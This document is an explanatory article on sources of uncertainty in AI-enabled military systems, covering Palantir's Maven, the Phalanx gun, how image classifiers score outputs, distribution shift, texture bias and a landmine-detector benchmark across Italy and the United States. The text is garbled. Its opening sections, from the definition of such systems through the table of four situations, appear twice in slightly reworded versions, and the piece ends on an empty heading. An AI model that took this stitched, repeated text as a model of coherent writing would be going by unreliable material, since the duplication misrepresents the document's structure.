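# Sources of Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Military Systems

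## What is an AI-enabled military system, and what is uncertain about it?

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or piece of command software in which artificial intelligence does part of the work, usually a narrow part. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists programs that pick out targets in camera images, steer uncrewed vehicles, combine readings from several sensors, suggest tactics to a commander or help to analyse intelligence. Most such programs now use machine learning, so engineers fit them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Armed forces want them because they can handle problems that hand-written rules alone cannot, especially recognising things in images. But they sometimes behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users foresaw. When a program helps decide what to shoot at, such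 behaviour can cause unintended deaths.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A familiar example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and other navies have long mounted on ships as a last defence against missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself. A decision-support system is software that advises people who decide on the use of force, for example by proposing targets. The best-known one in service is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces.

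Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drone video and radar. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures draw yellow boxes around potential targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target. The head of the US agency that oversaw Maven until this year said it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or one every three or four seconds. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military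 System* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported in September that, by a Pentagon official's count, more than 100,000 personnel use the system. A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties, but discussions of military AI often conflate them. The Phalanx can fire on its own, but according to public descriptions it follows criteria that engineers wrote. Maven uses learned models but does not fire weapons. A drone that used a learned model to recognize targets and attacked them on its own would have both properties. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that the line between conventional autonomous weapons and newer AI-powered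 ones is poorly defined, and that existing treaties do not draw it. It is hard to establish from public sources how many weapons in service combine autonomy with machine learning. In 2021, Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* noted that no nation had explicitly declared itself ready to let a machine target and fire on people without human involvement.

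### How a learned model arrives at an answer

To build a program that recognises trucks, buses and tanks in aerial photographs, a team gathers tens of thousands or millions of photographs, and people label each one with the right answer. The model starts as a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set more or less at random. A training program runs one photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this for each training photograph and goes through the whole set many times. The team keeps some photographs out of training and uses them at the end to test how often the finished model is right about pictures it hasn't seen.

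For a new photograph the model produces a label and a score. In a common design the formula yields a raw value $z_i$ for each label $i$, and a last step converts the raw values into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With raw values of 3 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for tank, the scores come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system reports "truck, 0.84". The formula does not guarantee that this score is the probability of being right, although it looks like one. The scores must also add up to 1 across the listed labels, so the system divides the full score among truck, bus and tank even for a photograph of a haystack, unless the designers included a label for "none of these".

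Kostopoulos (2019) points out in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that data enter the process during training and again each time the program runs. A wrong label can therefore come from the training photographs or from the new one. Popular Science describes an example from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

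An engineer writing a rule by hand might specify that a ship's gun fires at anything approaching faster than a certain speed, within a certain range and on a course that will hit the ship. Anyone who reads the rule can work out how the gun would respond to a given track before any such track exists. They can also see what the rule leaves out, such as who is on board the approaching craft. Nobody can read a learned model with ten million weights in this way. Its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and no line of it refers to buses, tanks or anything else that a person could look up and check.

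### Uncertain to whom

Commanders made fatal mistakes long before weapons used learned models. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares two of them. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade on a mission that ought to have involved little uncertainty, since the intended target was a known, stationary building. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort over northern Iraq, American fighters facing a moving, unidentified potential threat shot down two American helicopters. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Both crews misidentified what they were attacking. AI may well reduce that kind of error, as its advocates usually argue, but it also adds uncertainty about the system itself.

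*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, by the legal scholar Kwik (2025), illustrates this uncertainty about the system itself with a hypothetical case. During a one-month operation, autonomous drones kill several local civilians because the patterns on the region's traditional clothing trigger false identifications. Reviewers had tested the drone extensively, including on typical regional dress, but the error occurs only when the camera captures the pattern from one specific angle, and the tests never revealed it. Several platoons flying the same model in the region report similar incidents. Kwik calls the error a hallucination, but that term is more often used for chatbots that invent facts, and "misclassification" would be enough. Because he constructed the case so that nobody is to blame, it shows how a careful force could suffer such a failure but is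 not evidence of how often real forces do.

A system's behaviour is uncertain for a given person, in given conditions, to the extent that this person cannot foresee it. The drone's behaviour was therefore uncertain to the people around it, even though its weights were fixed and it did what they implied. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treat predictability in much this way. They say it depends on the surroundings and on the user's capacity to understand the system, and that it is not static or universally measurable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, that a system may be intelligible in principle and still be a black box to a user without technical training.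 So a platoon that has seen the drone fail knows about a failure that a neighbouring platoon does not, and an enemy may know about it before either of them.

Predicting what a system will do is different from understanding why it does it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) calls these predictability and understandability. People can predict the behaviour of a dog or an old car quite well without knowing how it works inside. Conversely, an engineer may know precisely how a drone's software is built but be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing what it will encounter. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what AI systems will do even when they function as designed.

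### Chance, missing knowledge and unlisted failures

Some of what a commander cannot foresee is due to chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Browne and Bailey give the example of a system with a 5% error rate in ideal conditions. Such a system will make about ten errors per 200 images on average, but four or sixteen on any given day would not be unusual, and more study of its average performance will not predict that day's number.

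The 5% error rate is itself an estimate, and the uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. If testers saw ten errors in 200 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. If they saw 1,000 errors in 20,000 images, the range shrinks to between 4.7% and 5.3%. More testing narrows this range but does not reduce the daily scatter in errors. Both calculations assume that the battlefield will produce the same mix of images as the test. A difference between the two, which engineers call distribution shift, can invalidate both calculations.

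The uncertainty about Kwik's drone comes from missing knowledge. A model with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same output for the same image, so anyone who had known about the pattern and the angle could have predicted the error. Only who walked past, and when, was a matter of chance. Every copy of the drone has the same fault, which is why several platoons ran into it. Browne and Bailey contrast mechanical systems, which tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context. That seems right as long as one adds that the drone's failure is perfectly repeatable too, although nobody knows the conditions that cause it until it has happened.

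Missing knowledge is easier to deal with when somebody can state it as a question. If nobody has tested how well a model works in fog, for example, a team can try it on a foggy morning. Popular Science observes that if tests have shown that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error in battle. It also describes an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people. If that error had never come up in testing, and nobody had thought of radiators as a risk, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until the shooting was over.

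*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, is about failures that nobody has thought of in advance. The report argues that autonomous systems need data from their surroundings that match the data used to develop them. Such data are hard to get in war, so the systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". In everyday speech, each of these failures would be an unknown unknown. The title calls them known unknowns because a commander can be sure that such failures exist without being able to name one.

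Autonomous systems differ from other complex weapons in the range of ways they can fail. In UNIDIR (2021), the press release for the report, Holland Michel grants that all complex weapon systems fail and calls autonomous ones unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong. UNIDIR's own earlier paper, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), notes that any complex, hazardous technology can do harm that its designers never intended. Engineers can list most of the ways a fuze can go wrong, but a recognition model could in principle go wrong on any of an enormous number of images, and its makers have no comparable list. Spazian and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to hold anyone to account for a fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated,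 yet the fact that all autonomous systems fail may be a reason to anticipate harm.

### Two sources, four situations

Kwik traces the uncertainty to the model and its setting. Algorithmic uncertainty arises because nobody can work out how the model will respond to every possible input. Environmental uncertainty comes from the setting, which determines how varied those inputs are. He calls the combination "a toxic mix". Crossing the two in a table, which Kwik does not do himself, makes his claim easier to see.

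| What a commander can foresee | Fixed setting | Changing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based device | Nearly every response; most surprises are breakdowns | The response to any given input, but not which inputs will turn up |
| Opaque learned model | Roughly how often it errs, but not on which item or why | If the setting is also contested: neither the particular errors nor, with any confidence, their rate |

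An alarm in a locked depot rings when something interrupts a beam across the doorway. The rule is short and the doorway doesn't change, so the remaining uncertainty comes from worn parts and bad wiring. A maintenance crew can record how often these cause failures.

A rule-based device is harder to predict when it is used at sea. An engineer who knows the speed, range and heading of an approaching object can say whether a gun like the Phalanx will fire at it, but not whether a friendly aircraft will someday fly a course that meets the criteria for firing. If one does, investigators have a good chance of finding the rule responsible. Large systems may be harder to predict and investigate, because thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways that no one reading the code would spot. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions within and between systems, which they think are even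 more likely where machine learning is involved.

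## What is an AI-enabled military system, and what is uncertain about it?

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or piece of command software that uses artificial intelligence for part of its work, usually a narrow part. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists programs that pick out targets in camera images, steer uncrewed vehicles, combine readings from several sensors, suggest tactics to a commander or help analyse intelligence. Most such programs now rest on machine learning, so engineers fit them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Armed forces want them because they handle problems that hand-written rules alone cannot, especially recognising things in images. But they sometimes behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users foresaw. When a program helps decide what to shoot at, such behaviour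 can cause unintended deaths.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An old and familiar example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and other navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself. A decision-support system is software that advises people who decide on the use of force, for example by proposing targets. The best-known one in service is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces.

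Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with the labelling of drone imagery. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drone video and radar. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures draw yellow boxes around potential targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to which target. The head of the US agency that oversaw Maven at the time said in March 2026 that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report relayed in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military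 System* (2026). More than 100,000 people now use Maven, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties, but discussions of military AI often conflate them. The Phalanx fires by itself, but as far as public descriptions show, it follows criteria that engineers wrote. Maven contains learned models but does not fire weapons. A drone that hunted targets on its own, using a learned model to perceive them, would combine the two properties. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that nobody has clearly distinguished conventional autonomous weapons from newer AI-powered ones, and that existing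 treaties do not distinguish them at all. It is hard to establish from public sources how many weapons that combine both properties are in service. In 2021, Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* noted that no nation had explicitly said it was ready to let a machine target and fire on people with no human involved.

### How a learned model arrives at an answer

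Suppose a team wants a program that recognises trucks, buses and tanks in aerial photographs. The team gathers tens of thousands or millions of photographs, and people label each one with the right answer. The model starts as a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. A training program runs one photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this with the next photograph, and goes through the whole training set many times. The team keeps some photographs out of training and uses them at the end to test how often the finished model gets unfamiliar pictures right.

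For a new photograph the model produces a label and a score. In a common design the formula yields a raw value $z_i$ for each label $i$, and a last step converts the raw values into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With raw values of 3 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for tank, the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system reports "truck, 0.84". The formula doesn't guarantee that the system has an 84% chance of being right, although the score looks like a probability. The scores must also add up to 1 across the listed labels, so the formula divides the total among truck, bus and tank even when the photograph shows a haystack, unless the designers included a label for "none of these".

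Kostopoulos (2019) points out in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that data enter the process twice, once in training and again each time the program runs. A wrong label can therefore come from the training photographs or from the new photograph being classified. Popular Science reports an example from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated in a video an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

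An engineer can write a rule by hand that fires a ship's gun when something approaches faster than a certain speed, within a certain range and on a course that will hit the ship. Anyone who reads the code can work out in advance what the gun would do about a given track. They can also see what the rule leaves out, such as who is on board the approaching craft. A learned model with ten million weights cannot be read this way, because its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data and no line of it concerns buses, tanks or anything else a person could look up and check.

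### Uncertain to whom

Commanders made fatal mistakes long before weapons used machine learning, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares two of them. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade on a mission that should have involved little uncertainty, because the intended target was a known, fixed building. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort over northern Iraq, American fighters shot down two American helicopters. The potential threat in that case was moving and unidentified, and one government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In both cases, people misidentified what they were attacking. AI may well reduce that kind of error, as its advocates usually argue, but it also adds uncertainty about the system itself.

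In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025), a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical failure that testing missed. Autonomous drones kill several local civilians during a one-month operation because patterns on the region's traditional clothing trigger false identifications. The reviewers had tested the drone extensively and allowed for typical regional dress, but the error occurs only when the camera captures the pattern from one specific angle, and the tests did not reveal it. Several platoons flying the same drones in the region report similar incidents. Kwik calls the error a hallucination, but that term is more often used for chatbots inventing facts, and "misclassification" would be sufficient. Because the case is invented, and designed so that nobody is to blame, it shows how a careful force could suffer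 such a failure but is not evidence of how often real forces do.

A system's behaviour is uncertain for a given person, in given conditions, to the extent that this person cannot foresee it. If the drone's weights were fixed, it did what those weights implied, but the people around it could still be unable to foresee what it would do. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability in much this way. It says that predictability is not static or universally measurable, and that it depends on the surroundings and on the user's capacity to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds, following the scholar Jenna Burrell, that a system may be intelligible in principle and still be a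 black box to a user without technical training. A platoon that has seen the drone fail therefore knows something about it that a neighbouring platoon does not, and an enemy may have learned it before either of them.

Predicting what a system will do is also different from understanding why it does it. Holland Michel (2020) calls these predictability and understandability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*. People can predict the behaviour of a dog or an old car quite well without knowing how it works inside. An engineer, on the other hand, may know exactly how a drone's software works but be unable to predict the drone's behaviour because they don't know what it will encounter. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what AI systems will do even when they function as designed.

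### Chance, missing knowledge and unlisted failures

Some of what a commander cannot foresee is due to chance. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. Browne and Bailey give the example of a system with a 5% error rate in ideal conditions. Over 200 images, such a system will make about ten errors on average, but four or sixteen would not be unusual, and even a better estimate of the average would not let the commander predict the exact number on a given day.

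The 5% error rate is itself an estimate, and it is uncertain because of missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). If testers saw ten errors in 200 images, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 9%. If they saw 1,000 errors in 20,000 images, the range shrinks to between 4.7% and 5.3%. More testing narrows this range but does not reduce the daily variation in errors. Both calculations assume that the battlefield will present the same mix of images as the test did. A difference between the two, which engineers call distribution shift, can invalidate them.

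The uncertainty about Kwik's drone comes from missing knowledge. A model with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same output for the same image, so anyone who had known about the pattern and the angle could have predicted the error. Only who walked past, and when, was a matter of chance. Every copy of the drone has the same fault, which would explain why several platoons ran into it. Browne and Bailey contrast mechanical systems, which tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context. That seems right as long as one adds that the drone's failure is repeatable too, although nobody knows which conditions produce it until it has happened.

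Missing knowledge is easier to deal with when someone can state it as a question. For example, if nobody knows how well a model works in fog, a team can test it on a foggy morning. Popular Science gives the example of a targeting camera that might mistake trees for civilians. If tests have revealed this error, soldiers can watch for it in battle. The magazine's other example is an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people. If nobody had anticipated this error and it never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until the shooting was over.

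*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR report, deals with failures that nobody has thought of in advance. It argues that autonomous systems need data from their surroundings that match the data used in their development, and that war makes such data hard to get, so the systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A "known unknown" usually means a specific question that people know they cannot yet answer. The title instead refers to unforeseen failures as a class, because a commander can be sure that such failures exist without being able to name one.

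Autonomous systems differ from other complex weapons in how many ways they can fail. Engineers can list most of the ways a fuze can go wrong, but the makers of a recognition model have no comparable list, because the model could in principle go wrong on any of an enormous number of images. In the press release for the report, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as granting that all complex weapon systems fail, but calling autonomous ones unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since UNIDIR's earlier paper also recognises unintended harm from other technologies. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) grants that any complex, hazardous technology can do harm that its designers never intended. Spazian and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to hold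 anyone to account for a fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet the fact that all autonomous systems fail may be a reason to anticipate harm.

### Two sources, four situations

Kwik traces the uncertainty to two sources, which he calls "a toxic mix" when combined. Algorithmic uncertainty arises because nobody can work out how the model will respond to every possible input. Environmental uncertainty comes from the setting, which determines how varied those inputs are.

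| What a commander can foresee | Fixed setting | Changing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based device | Nearly every response; most surprises are breakdowns | The response to any given input, but not which inputs will turn up |
| Opaque learned model | Roughly how often it errs, but not on which item or why | In a setting that an enemy also contests: neither the particular errors nor, with any confidence, their rate |

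An alarm in a locked depot rings when something crosses a beam in the doorway. Because the rule is simple and the doorway doesn't change, the remaining uncertainty comes from worn parts and bad wiring. A maintenance crew can record how often these cause failures.

A rule-based device is harder to predict at sea. An engineer who knows the speed, range and heading of an approaching object can say whether a gun like the Phalanx will fire at it, but not whether a friendly aircraft will someday fly a course that meets the firing criteria. If one does, investigators have a good chance of finding the rule responsible. Even this is doubtful for large systems, because thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways that no one reading the code would notice. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions within and between systems, and think they are even more likely when machine learning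 is involved.

A learned model in a fixed setting, such as one that inspects machined parts under constant lighting, is more predictable than its opacity would suggest. Its error rate over a few thousand parts will probably be close to next month's rate. That is useful to know even though, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds, nobody can ever be completely confident in how an opaque system will behave. The same limit applies to the depot alarm. Engineers can sometimes make a setting more uniform. Kwik gives the example of roads, where clear signs and less clutter reduce the range of things a self-driving car may meet. Self-driving cars still crash, however, and Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, cites an analysis of San Francisco crash reports that found four general crash modes, including missed detections. Armies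 can rarely control a battlefield in this way, and Kwik thinks it feasible only in areas under near-complete friendly control.

People cannot read the rule that Kwik's drone follows, and the setting in which it operates changes. Suppose the region has ten kinds of garment and a camera can see them from twelve angles. Testers who try every garment from one angle, and one garment from every angle, cover all the garments and angles in 21 trials but leave 99 of the 120 pairings untried. Adding five kinds of light and six distances gives 3,600 combinations, and dust would add more. The measured error rate is also a poor guide, because testers obtained it on a mix of scenes that will differ from the mix in war. Kwik's larger claim, that technical means alone cannot remove the uncertainty, depends heavily on this situation.

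He counts the enemy as part of the environment, along with the environment's complexity and constant change. This is slightly misleading because an enemy, unlike bad weather, can deliberately look for a model's faults. An enemy who learned about the cloth could drape it over dummies to draw the drones' fire, and the drones' owners might not know why it worked.

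## Why does a system that passed its tests do worse in a new place?

If a model makes few errors on photographs it did not train on, it has done more than memorise. But the test photographs usually come from the same flights over the same country as the training photographs, so a low error count is only weak evidence of how the model will do elsewhere.

Statisticians describe the supply of photographs as a joint distribution, written $P(x,y)$. It gives the probability of meeting a particular image $x$ together with its right label $y$, such as "tank". The error rate of a model $f$ is the total probability of all the cases it gets wrong:

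$$\text{error}_P(f)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,[f(x)\neq y]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer differs from the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The count on the test photographs estimates this sum. In another country the images come from a different distribution, $Q(x,y)$. The model still gives the same answer to any given image, but the probabilities in the sum have changed.

Suppose a model misjudges 1% of desert images and 60% of snowy ones. If 98% of the test images show desert and the rest show snow, its overall error rate is about 2.2%, and it passes. On a winter front where 90% of images show snow and the rest show desert, the same model's error rate is about 54%.

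A careful team could have predicted this, because its test included some snow. It could have estimated the error rate on the winter front by weighting each test image by $Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$, which is how many times more common such an image is on the front than in the test. This does not work for anything the test left out, because $P(x,y)$ is then zero and there are no images to weight. If the test has no images of snow, the error rate on snow could be anything from 0 to 100%, and adding a million desert images would not narrow that range.

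### What can differ between two places

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a label given an image, and $P(x\mid y)$ is the probability of an image given a label. Engineers name the kinds of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

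Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. An army might train a tank detector on desert footage and take it to Norway. Snow and pine trees replace the sand, but anyone labelling a picture of a T-72 would still call it a tank. A detector that labelled every image correctly would do as well in Norway as in the desert, but a real one does worse if the kinds of images it often gets wrong are more common there.

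Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, the share of each label, while the images for each label look the same as before. For example, it happens when most of the enemy's tanks leave a valley and the farm traffic stays.

Concept drift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, meaning that the right answer for the same image changes. If a model labels vehicles as friendly or hostile, and the enemy starts driving captured friendly vehicles, some images that were correctly labeled "friendly" should now be labeled "hostile". Crossing a border can have the same effect, though "drift" suggests slow change over time. A pickup truck with a heavy gun on the back may belong to insurgents on one side and to an allied militia on the other. Whether concept drift occurs also depends on what the labels describe, since "pickup" would be correct on both sides.

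A move from one theatre of war to another usually involves several of these shifts at once, and each needs a different remedy. Someone who knows the new class proportions can correct for label shift with simple arithmetic. Covariate shift usually requires new images. After concept drift, some old images have labels that are now wrong, so training on more of the old images can make the model worse.

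### Rare targets and false alarms

Label shift, a change in how common targets are, can ruin a detector's usefulness even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets, wrongly flags 2% of other objects, and scans 20,000 objects. If one object in five is a target, it flags 3,800 of the 4,000 targets and 320 of the 16,000 other objects, so about 92% of its alarms are right.

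If only one object in 200 is a target, there are 100 targets among the 20,000 objects. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 398 of the 19,900 other objects, so about 19% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the objects are targets,

$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. It rises from 97.4% to 98.0%, because the detector is right about nearly all non-targets and there are now more of them. For 92% of alarms to be correct again, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%, or one non-target in 2,500.

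Project Maven first fielded its algorithms in Somalia, to pick out objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of their detections there were wrong. The algorithms may have been bad, but decent ones could produce the same figure if most of the footage showed empty scrubland. The figure also leaves out the people and vehicles that the algorithms missed, which are harder to count because nothing flagged them.

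### Texture instead of shape

Covariate shift does the most harm when a model relies on a cue that works only in the old place. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model uses a cue that correlates with the right label in the training data but that its makers did not intend it to use.

The best-known demonstration is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They took a photograph of a cat and used software to replace its surface with elephant skin while keeping its outline. To people it was still a cat. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%. The next two labels were a lemur and a black swan, and together the three took 99.9% of the score, leaving almost nothing for any breed of cat. (Kwik uses the same example, but his main text has the animals the wrong way round.)

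The full experiment used 1,280 such images, each combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People saw an image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks. Many of the images were so odd that neither people nor networks chose the shape or the texture, and the percentages exclude those cases.

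Ordinary training doesn't discourage the shortcut, because texture alone is enough for a good score on ImageNet, the large collection of web photographs the networks had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of an animal. The right label was still among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

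They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the right answer. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with nearly every kind of distortion they tried, with blur an exception. The ordinary ResNet-50 included the right answer in its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures did so for 82.6% of normal photographs, so shape carried over to unfamiliar pictures much better than texture did.

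The images were artificial and the networks are now old, so the percentages do not transfer to current military systems. The problem persists, however, and *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) describes recent work on measuring and strengthening a network's preference for shape. On a battlefield, mud, snow, fresh paint and netting all change how a vehicle's surface looks, and an enemy can change it on purpose. A detector may pass every test in the desert by recognizing dusty green steel, or the sand around it, rather than the vehicle's shape.

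### The same detectors in Italy and the United States

To measure how much worse a detector does in a new place, researchers have to test it in both a familiar setting and a new one. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 detectors this way on two kinds of small landmine lying on the surface. All the detectors trained on pictures of replica or inert mines on grass and gravel in Italy. The team then tested them on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States.

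Their main score, average precision, needs some explanation. A detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A box counts as right if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one enough. The usual rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. Recall is the share of targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision sums this up as the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

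$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

The table gives recall and average precision over the two kinds of mine for five of the 35 detectors. An average precision of 30% does not mean that the detector finds 30% of the targets.

| Detector | Average precision, Italy | Average precision, US | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8% | 47.0% | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| YOLOv8-Medium | 88.8% | 48.6% | 83.0% | 31.6% |
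| RT-DETR-XLarge | 78.8% | 18.7% | 70.2% | 18.4% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0% | 79.9% | 80.5% | 67.5% |

All 35 detectors did worse in the United States than in Italy, but the size of the drop varied widely. YOLOv12-Small ranked first in Italy, so a buyer with only the Italian results would probably have picked it, but it missed six in ten mines in the United States. RF-DETR-Large ranked 18th in Italy and first in the United States. However, it processes only about 22 images a second on a data-centre chip, compared with about 400 for YOLOv12-Small, and speed matters on a small drone. Larger versions of a design were not reliably better than smaller ones in the United States.

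Much of the detectors' apparent failure on the original version of the dataset came from errors in its labels. Lekhak and colleagues checked the labels picture by picture and found unlabeled mines, boxes around nothing, and boxes in the wrong place. In the Italian pictures, the original boxes matched only about half of the corrected ones. The worst error was in the American labels, where the code numbers of the two mines were swapped, so a detector that found a mine and named it correctly was marked wrong.

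The team measured the effect with five sizes of the YOLOv8 detector. With the original labels, the detectors averaged 69.4% in Italy and 10.1% in the United States, a gap of 59 points. When the researchers swapped the code numbers back and regraded the same answers, the American average rose to 35.0%. After they corrected all the labels and retrained the detectors, the averages were 87.5% in Italy and 42.9% in the United States, still a gap of 45 points. Labelling errors can therefore exaggerate how much worse a model does in a new place, so readers of such results should check who labelled the new pictures.

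The dataset also contains a label shift. About 27% of the Italian test pictures show a mine, compared with 81% of the American ones. With more mines to find, a larger share of the detectors' boxes should have been correct in the United States. But for YOLOv8-Medium, that share (its precision) fell from 90.9% to 70.6%, so the change in how the pictures look must have outweighed the change in the share that show a mine.

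These results can't establish which part of that look lowered performance, because the vegetation, slope, camera angle, distance and colour of some of the mines all changed along with the country. They also cover only one move, between two sets of pictures. But an earlier drone study by Baur and colleagues, which Lekhak and colleagues cite, also found lower accuracy on unfamiliar scenes. Accuracy at finding one of the two kinds of mine was 99.3% when the researchers had kept the test scenes partly out of training, and 71.5% when they had kept them out completely.

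### Why military pictures are scarce

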